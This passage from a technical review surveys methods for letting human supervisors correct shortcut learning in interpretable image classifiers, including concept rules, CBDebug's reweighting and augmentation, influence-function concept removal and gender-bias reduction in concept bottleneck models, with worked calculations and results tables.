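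On CUB, combining each model's ten most important concepts gave 63 different concepts, compared with 51 for models trained separately from different random starting points. A supervisor can choose the model with the most sensible concepts. For example, one model gave a large weight to "jungle" when recognising deer, while another was about as accurate and relied on it less.

This method changes deeper parts of the network than Proto-RSet does, but it offers the supervisor only ten choices. If all ten use the same shortcut, the supervisor cannot select one that avoids it. The method also needs concept labels, and it checks accuracy on validation images that may contain the same confounder as the training images.

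*GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a part-prototype network for chest X-rays that lets a doctor give feedback on a single image by drawing a box around a finding and naming it. For each finding, the program averages the similarity between the boxed area and that finding's prototypes. If another finding scores more than 0.05 higher than the one the doctor named, the program displays a warning before using the feedback.

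In a test with simulated mistakes, the check caught 85% of them at a favourable setting, but far fewer when the researchers limited false alarms to a level realistic for a hospital. It also has the same weakness as a refusal in Proto-RSet, because both judge a correction against the trained network. A doctor who corrects the network's error also disagrees with it, and may get the same warning as a doctor who has made a mistake.

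## From rules about concepts to removal and retraining, 2021 to 2026

Proto-RSet and PIP-Net let a supervisor switch off a prototype in seconds, but this doesn't change the rest of the network, which was trained on confounded images. Other researchers have looked for ways to retrain a model so that it follows a general rule, such as "the background never matters". They began with models that describe an image by a fixed list of attributes, because a supervisor can state a rule about an attribute directly.

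### Rules over a table of objects

In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) began with a problem that pixel masks cannot easily correct. They trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits, with a different colour for each digit. The network classified every training image correctly but only 23% of test images, where the colours no longer matched the digits. When it mistook a zero for a nine, the Grad-CAM map correctly highlighted the zero but could not show that the network was using the digit's colour.

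Their own model has two parts. The first finds the objects in a scene and fills in a table, with one row per object and columns for its position, shape, size, material and colour. The second predicts the class from this table, and the program computes how much each entry contributed to the prediction. A supervisor corrects the model by marking entries that should not matter, and training penalises the model for using them. Each correction can apply to a single image, a class or the whole dataset.

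To test this, Stammer and colleagues created CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-drawn scenes with simple solid objects. In the version with three classes, scenes of the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training images but has a random colour in the test images. The second class has a similar confounder, a small sphere that is always metal in training, and the third has none. A program supplied the corrections.

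| Model | Confounded validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Convolutional network, corrected with pixel masks | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Table-based model | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Table-based model, corrected with rules | 100% | 91.3% |

The masks focused the network on the cube, but it still relied on the cube's colour. In a version with seven classes, masks helped more, raising test accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%, but the table-based model with rules was still better, at 95.0%.

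For these results, the program gave the model the complete definition of each class. Someone debugging a model is more likely to notice a single fault, so the researchers also tested the single rule that the colour grey never matters. This rule raised accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes are equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. The results varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that a correct rule can remove one shortcut and still cause errors elsewhere.

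The rules also depend on a reliable table of attributes. The first part of the model had learned the attributes from labelled scenes, and when the researchers gave the second part a perfect table, the corrected model made almost no mistakes. It is much harder to produce such a table from photographs of birds.

### Faulty concepts and faulty use of good concepts

The rules of Stammer and colleagues change how a model uses its attributes and assume that the attributes themselves are right. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models*, argued that both can be wrong and that each fault needs a different correction. They proposed three steps for a prediction with a bad explanation:

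1. Check whether some of the model's concepts are good enough to determine the right class. Good concepts are also meaningful, easy to interpret and roughly independent of each other.
2. If so, correct only the weights with which the model combines them.
3. If not, correct the concepts, either by labelling them or by marking what should and should not activate them.

The second step is enough to fix a model that counts water as evidence for a waterbird. Fixing a "webbed feet" unit that responds to water requires the third step.

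Correcting the weights is difficult when the concepts can change during retraining. An instruction not to use unit 7 becomes meaningless if unit 7 learns something else. Another unit can also relearn the rejected concept, as with the blue squares next to the auklets.

Bontempelli and colleagues therefore proposed storing the rejected concepts in a memory M and penalising the weight of any unit that resembles one of them:

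Σ(c in M) Σⱼ wⱼ² κ(c, cⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of the current unit cⱼ, and κ measures the unit's similarity to the rejected concept c on a scale from 0 to 1. If a supervisor has rejected the concept "water", a new unit with a weight of 2 and a similarity of 0.9 to the old water unit adds 2² × 0.9 = 3.6 to the loss. A beak unit with the same weight and a similarity of 0.05 adds 0.2.

The simplest way to measure how similar two units are is to check whether they are active on the same images, but Bontempelli and colleagues point out that this would make "wheel" and "licence plate" look alike, because cars have both. Confounded data make this worse. If every training photograph of a gull shows water, the beak unit and the water unit are active on the same photographs, and the penalty would discourage both. Comparing where in the image the units are active avoids this problem.

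The proposal contained no experiments. Some of the same researchers then developed ProtoPDebug. It also compares current prototypes with rejected content, but it penalises the prototypes' activation on that content instead of their weight.

### Estimating a removal without retraining

Retraining takes time, so *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* estimates its result instead. The method uses influence functions, a statistical tool for predicting how a model's parameters would change if its training data were different. To remove a concept, it calculates

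new parameters ≈ old parameters − H⁻¹ g

where g is the gradient of the training loss without the concept, taken at the old parameters, and H contains the second derivatives.

In the invented network from the discussion of Proto-RSet, the beak has a weight of 2 and water has a weight of 1. After water is removed, the slope of the loss with respect to the beak's weight is −0.06 and the second derivative is 0.12. The formula raises the beak's weight by 0.06/0.12 = 0.5, to 2.5, the same value Proto-RSet found. The result is exact here because the invented loss is quadratic, but it is an approximation for a real network.

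A concept bottleneck model needs two such updates, first to the concept predictor and then to the label predictor, whose inputs have changed. Removing a concept reduces the number of parameters, so the method temporarily fills the concept's place with zeros.

The researchers removed ten random concepts from a model of the CUB birds and one from a model of knee X-rays:

| Model | F1 after retraining | F1 of the estimate | Time to retrain | Time to estimate |
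|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.781 | 0.779 | 87 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Knee X-rays | 0.845 | 0.840 | 259 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

By these figures the estimate is more than 100 times faster, although elsewhere the paper reports only that it is more than three times faster. The same calculation can rank concepts by importance. Removing the highest-ranked concepts lowered F1 for birds by more than 0.025, while removing the lowest-ranked changed F1 by less than 0.005.

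Because the researchers chose the concepts at random, the experiment does not show whether the method removes a shortcut. At best, the method produces the same model as ordinary retraining on the same confounded images, and that model may use the confounder in a new way. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) contains the same kind of derivation for removed concepts, so the limitation applies there too.

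### CBDebug

Enouen and Galhotra give two reasons why removing a concept may not be enough. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, or the model may have relied so heavily on the removed concept that it can no longer classify images well. An early version of their work, *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention*, attributes the problem to concept predictors that are incomplete or that mix several concepts.

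Better retraining methods exist for ordinary networks, but many need to know the confounder in every training image, such as whether each bird is on land or water. CBDebug derives this information from a supervisor's judgements on whole concepts:

1. **Removal.** The supervisor looks through the model's concepts and rejects those that should not matter.
2. **Labelling.** The program records how strongly each rejected concept is active in every training image. A high score for "beach" then serves as a label saying that the photograph shows a beach.
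3. **Reweighting.** Images that break the link between the rejected concepts and the class receive more weight in training.
4. **Augmentation.** The program adds rejected concepts to images that follow the link, while keeping their class labels.
5. **Retraining.** The model trains on the new images and weights. This changes the whole network in PIP-Net but only the final layer in a post-hoc CBM.

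The supervisor judges concepts and never labels images. If the supervisor rejects five of the model's 20 concepts, those five decisions produce five scores for each of the thousands of training images.

### Calculating one weight

To compute the weights, CBDebug uses permutation weighting. The program makes two lists. The first pairs each image's scores for the rejected concepts with its correct class. The second pairs the same scores with shuffled classes, so that the background no longer predicts the class. A small classifier then learns to tell which list a pair came from. If it gives a probability η that the pair came from the shuffled list, the image's weight is

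u = η / (1 − η)

A pair that is much more common in the shuffled list than in the real one gets a large weight.

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which 1,113 show waterbirds and 3,554 have a land background. Suppose the only rejected concept is water and the model always detects it correctly. After shuffling, the expected number of waterbirds on land is 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 = 825, but the real data contain only 56. For an image of a waterbird on land, an ideal classifier would therefore give η = 825 / (825 + 56) = 0.936, and the image's weight would be 825 / 56, or about 14.7.

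The table shows the same calculation for all four groups. The last column gives the average weights CBDebug computed from one user-study participant's feedback.

| Group | Real images | Expected after shuffling | Ideal weight | CBDebug's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 953 | 5.18 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 825 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
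| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 288 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

With the ideal weights, land backgrounds make up 74% of the total weight for both landbirds and waterbirds, so the background does not help predict the class. With CBDebug's average weights, they make up about 88% for landbirds and 39% for waterbirds, compared with 95% and 5% before. The link between background and class is much weaker but still present. One likely reason is that concept scores do not identify the background perfectly.

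### Adding rejected concepts to images

Large weights on a few images can make training unstable, since 56 photographs then have to represent all waterbirds on land. Augmentation reduces this problem by changing images that follow the usual pattern. The probability that the program changes an image is

((highest weight − u) / (highest weight − lowest weight))^γ

where γ was 2 in most experiments. With the ideal weights above, the program would change every waterbird on water, 93% of the landbirds on land, 44% of the landbirds on water and none of the waterbirds on land.

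For PIP-Net, the program pastes in patches that strongly activate the rejected prototypes. For a post-hoc CBM, it blends the photograph, weighted at 75%, with a generated picture of a rejected concept, weighted at 25%. A photograph of a waterbird at sea might then contain some bamboo, which weakens water as a clue. But the program chooses the rejected concept at random, so it can also add more water to the same photograph.

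### Six sessions with graduate students

Enouen and Galhotra asked six computer science graduate students to debug models for two tasks, separating waterbirds from landbirds and cats from dogs. The cat and dog photographs came from MetaShift, with indoor or outdoor surroundings as the confounder. For each task, the students judged the prototypes of a PIP-Net and the named concepts of a post-hoc CBM. They saw ten patches for each prototype but only the text of each concept. The researchers trained three versions of every model, and two students judged each version.

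The table gives worst-group accuracy, with standard deviations. "Ordinary retraining" means removing the rejected concepts and then training on the same images without new weights or augmentation.

| Method | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs | Post-hoc CBM, birds | Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 71.9 ± 2.7% | 52.4 ± 2.0% | 25.8 ± 3.0% | 84.5 ± 2.2% |
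| Removal only | 74.4 ± 2.2% | 55.0 ± 2.6% | 13.9 ± 15.8% | 73.9 ± 15.0% |
| Ordinary retraining | 72.5 ± 1.0% | 53.3 ± 2.1% | 33.2 ± 6.4% | 84.4 ± 2.7% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 ± 1.9% | 52.4 ± 1.4% | | |
| Reweighting only | 74.2 ± 4.8% | 56.1 ± 1.3% | 55.6 ± 15.2% | 87.3 ± 1.8% |
| Augmentation only | 75.5 ± 2.9% | 55.6 ± 3.3% | 25.9 ± 11.4% | 86.3 ± 4.5% |
| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3% | 57.3 ± 3.1% | 51.9 ± 16.2% | 89.3 ± 1.3% |

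CBDebug improved on the original model in all four cases, and average accuracy also rose. The clearest result is for PIP-Net on birds, where the two parts of the method worked better together than either did alone. For the post-hoc CBM on birds, nearly all of the gain came from reweighting. The difference between 55.6% and 51.9% is too small to rank the two methods, since the standard deviations are about 15 points.

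ProtoPDebug did not help at all, but its designers built it for ProtoPNet and ran it for several rounds, while here it had one round on PIP-Net. The comparison is good evidence that CBDebug suits PIP-Net better, but weaker evidence that it would beat ProtoPDebug on ProtoPNet.

Learning from Failure, which needs no supervisor, is a more demanding comparison. It trains a deliberately biased network and gives more weight to images that this network classifies poorly. With PIP-Net it reached 75.4% on birds and 56.0% on cats and dogs. The students' judgements therefore added 4.0 points on birds but only 1.3 on cats and dogs, less than the variation between runs. CBDebug still gives a supervisor more control, for example to keep a concept that an automatic method would treat as a confounder.

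### Agreement about patches and words

The students agreed much more about patches than about words:

| Task | Agreement on PIP-Net's patches | Agreement on the post-hoc CBM's concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.9% | 51.4% |
| Cats and dogs | 82.4% | 44.8% |

If these figures are simply the share of concepts that both students judged the same way, the students agreed on words about as often as if they had tossed coins. This is surprising, because names are supposed to be the advantage of concept bottleneck models. Some of the names were hard to judge without a picture. "Blackness" and "fibrous", for example, could describe either a bird or its surroundings. A patch at least shows whether the unit responds to the bird.

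CBDebug improved the average result despite low agreement. Low agreement may be one reason the post-hoc CBM's results varied so much, but it is probably not the main one, because reweighting varied just as much when a language model made the judgements with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. Enouen and Galhotra attribute the variation to the post-hoc CBM's sensitivity to its random starting point and to chance during training.

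### When removal alone fails

Removing concepts slightly improved PIP-Net but made the post-hoc CBM worse. PIP-Net used between 100 and 200 prototypes, so it could still classify well without a few of them. The post-hoc CBM used only about 10 to 30 concepts, and removing "beach", "sea", "harbor" and "lake" left it with few for recognising waterbirds.

Ordinary retraining gave the post-hoc CBM new concepts, but some were new forms of the old confounder. After students rejected the background concepts, retraining added "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds. In the model for cats, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase", and both indicate an indoor photograph. This was possible because the model can use any of several hundred listed concepts, while the supervisor sees only those in use.

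After CBDebug, the most important concepts for waterbirds were "duck-like body", "hooked seabird beak" and the orange colour of several body parts. These sound right, but CLIP scores whole photographs, so the score for a concept such as "blue upper tail", which the corrected model used for landbirds, might still depend partly on a blue background. The rise in worst-group accuracy is therefore better evidence that the correction worked than the names of the new concepts.

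A linear final layer can easily select substitutes for the real concepts. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* reports a test that added irrelevant concepts computed from the scores of the real ones. On Waterbirds, with five concepts per class, these irrelevant concepts made up 78% of those selected by a linear layer and none of those selected by a layer based on decision trees.

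Removal without retraining can work in other designs. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, group CLIP's concepts into a few nodes, each of which combines single concepts and pairs. An invented node might compute

0.5 × water + 0.3 × min(water, webbed feet) + 0.2 × webbed feet

The program rejects water by deleting both terms that contain it and scaling up the rest, which leaves 1.0 × webbed feet. Kazmierczak and colleagues report that this did about as well on Waterbirds and CelebA as methods that need group labels or retraining. They decided in advance which concepts were confounders, so the result shows how well removal works when the list is complete. A supervisor who overlooks "harbor" would leave part of the shortcut in place.

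### A language model as the judge

Enouen and Galhotra tested whether GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model from 2023, could replace human supervisors in judging the concepts of post-hoc CBMs. They gave the model the task and the name of each concept, but no images. They instructed it to reject any concept that was not a physical attribute of the object and that might be associated with the class only because of biased data.

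The model rejected more concepts than the students did, but the results were similar. CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 58.3% on birds and from 84.5% to 87.5% on cats and dogs. Removal alone did even more harm than before on birds, lowering worst-group accuracy to 2.5%.

Because this feedback cost almost nothing, the researchers could also test CBDebug on CelebA's hair-colour task, in which gender is the confounder:

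| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 76.2% | 8.7% |
| Removal only | 19.9% | 6.5% |
| Ordinary retraining | 79.9% | 22.2% |
| Reweighting only | 73.9% | 53.3% |
| CBDebug | 68.7% | 51.3% |

The original model used "male face" as a sign of dark hair and "female face" as a sign of blond hair, so it failed on almost everyone in the worst group. CBDebug raised accuracy in that group by 42.6 points but lowered average accuracy by 7.5. Some loss is normal after removing a shortcut, but reweighting alone lowered average accuracy by only 2.3 points and did slightly better on the worst group. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from augmentation, perhaps because blending a face with a picture of another object hides the hair.

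CBDebug raised the AUROC on ISIC skin images from 0.393 to 0.580 in a test with confounders such as rulers, ink marks and dark corners. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the classifier went from worse than chance to slightly better, which is still too poor for clinical use.

A more recent language model would probably make better judgements, but they would still be based only on names, which do not show what a unit responds to. Enouen and Galhotra suggested using models that also accept images to judge patches, but did not test this.

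### Prepared lists and rules for single classes

The post-hoc CBMs had an unusually convenient list of concepts. It combined a general collection, which contained many backgrounds and household objects, with concepts chosen for each task, such as CUB's bird attributes. Enouen and Galhotra added the task-specific concepts because nothing in the general collection distinguished waterbirds from landbirds well, so students would otherwise have rejected every concept the model used. They also deleted "cat" and "dog" from the list for that task by hand.

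The list therefore contained both the confounder and good alternatives to it, and the instructions told the students that some candidates were suspicious. In practice, a list may lack either one. If "water" is missing, the supervisor cannot reject it and has no score to use as a label. Reweighting can still discourage the shortcut if the bird attributes are missing, but it cannot supply a better alternative. PIP-Net's results do not depend on a prepared list, because it learns its prototypes from the images.

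Unlike ProtoPDebug, CBDebug cannot reject a concept for a single class. If a classifier had to recognise both gulls and harbours and a user rejected water, the weights would break water's link with both classes, and the model would get worse at recognising harbours. Waterbirds does not have this problem, because the background is never a valid reason for predicting either of its two classes.

### Removing gendered concepts

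In the CelebA test, the confounder had concepts of its own that a judge could reject. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which information about gender is spread over many concepts. The models recognise 200 activities, such as frying or pedalling, in 20,792 photographs. Men appear in about 52% of the photographs, but within each activity the more common gender accounts for 61.5% of the photographs on average, so a model can use gender as a clue to the activity.

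The researchers measured bias amplification by training a program to guess a person's gender from the activity that the model predicted. They compared its success with what it could achieve from the true activities, after adding enough random errors to match the model's performance. If the program does better with the model's predictions, the model's mistakes follow gender more closely than chance would explain.

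A concept bottleneck model alone reduced bias amplification only slightly, from 8.68% for an ordinary network on the same backbone to 8.19%, even though most of its concepts had nothing to do with gender. To find the gendered ones, Tong and colleagues trained the same kind of model to predict gender and looked at the concepts with the largest weights. Some were easy to understand, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", but they also included "clay", "a mat" and "a goal". As a second approach, they asked a language model to rate the concepts by name.

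When the researchers removed the gendered concepts and retrained the model, bias did not fall. They suspect that the new model used other concepts to get the same information. Setting the concepts to zero in the old model, without retraining, lowered bias amplification by 0.5 percentage points for the 50 concepts from the first approach and 0.3 points for the 46 from the second. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 points in both cases.

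One example may explain why this had so little effect. For a photograph of someone frying food, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction. The most important ones, such as "a stove" and "a kitchen", made sense, but when the researchers kept only the top 25, the prediction changed to "cooking". The other 307 contributions were small and hard to interpret, yet together they were about as large as the top eight, so a person can't debug such a model by rejecting a few concepts by name.

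Two other changes worked better:

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44.1% | 8.68% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 41.5% | 8.19% |
| Strongest concepts only | 43.4% | 7.84% |
| Strongest concepts only, with adversarial training | 42.7% | 6.29% |

The first change keeps only the most active concepts in each image and sets the rest to zero, which removes many of the small contributions. The second, adversarial training, adds a program that predicts gender from the model's output and trains the model to make those predictions less accurate. Together, the changes reduced bias amplification by 28% compared with the ordinary network and by 23% compared with the original concept bottleneck model.

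Adversarial training needs a gender label for every training image, the kind of labeling CBDebug is designed to avoid. Tong and colleagues recommend adversarial training over removing concepts whenever such labels exist. They did not try reweighting the images by the scores of the gendered concepts, as CBDebug would. Reweighting might work better than their retraining on the unchanged biased data, but the scores of 50 concepts may not capture gender information spread over hundreds.
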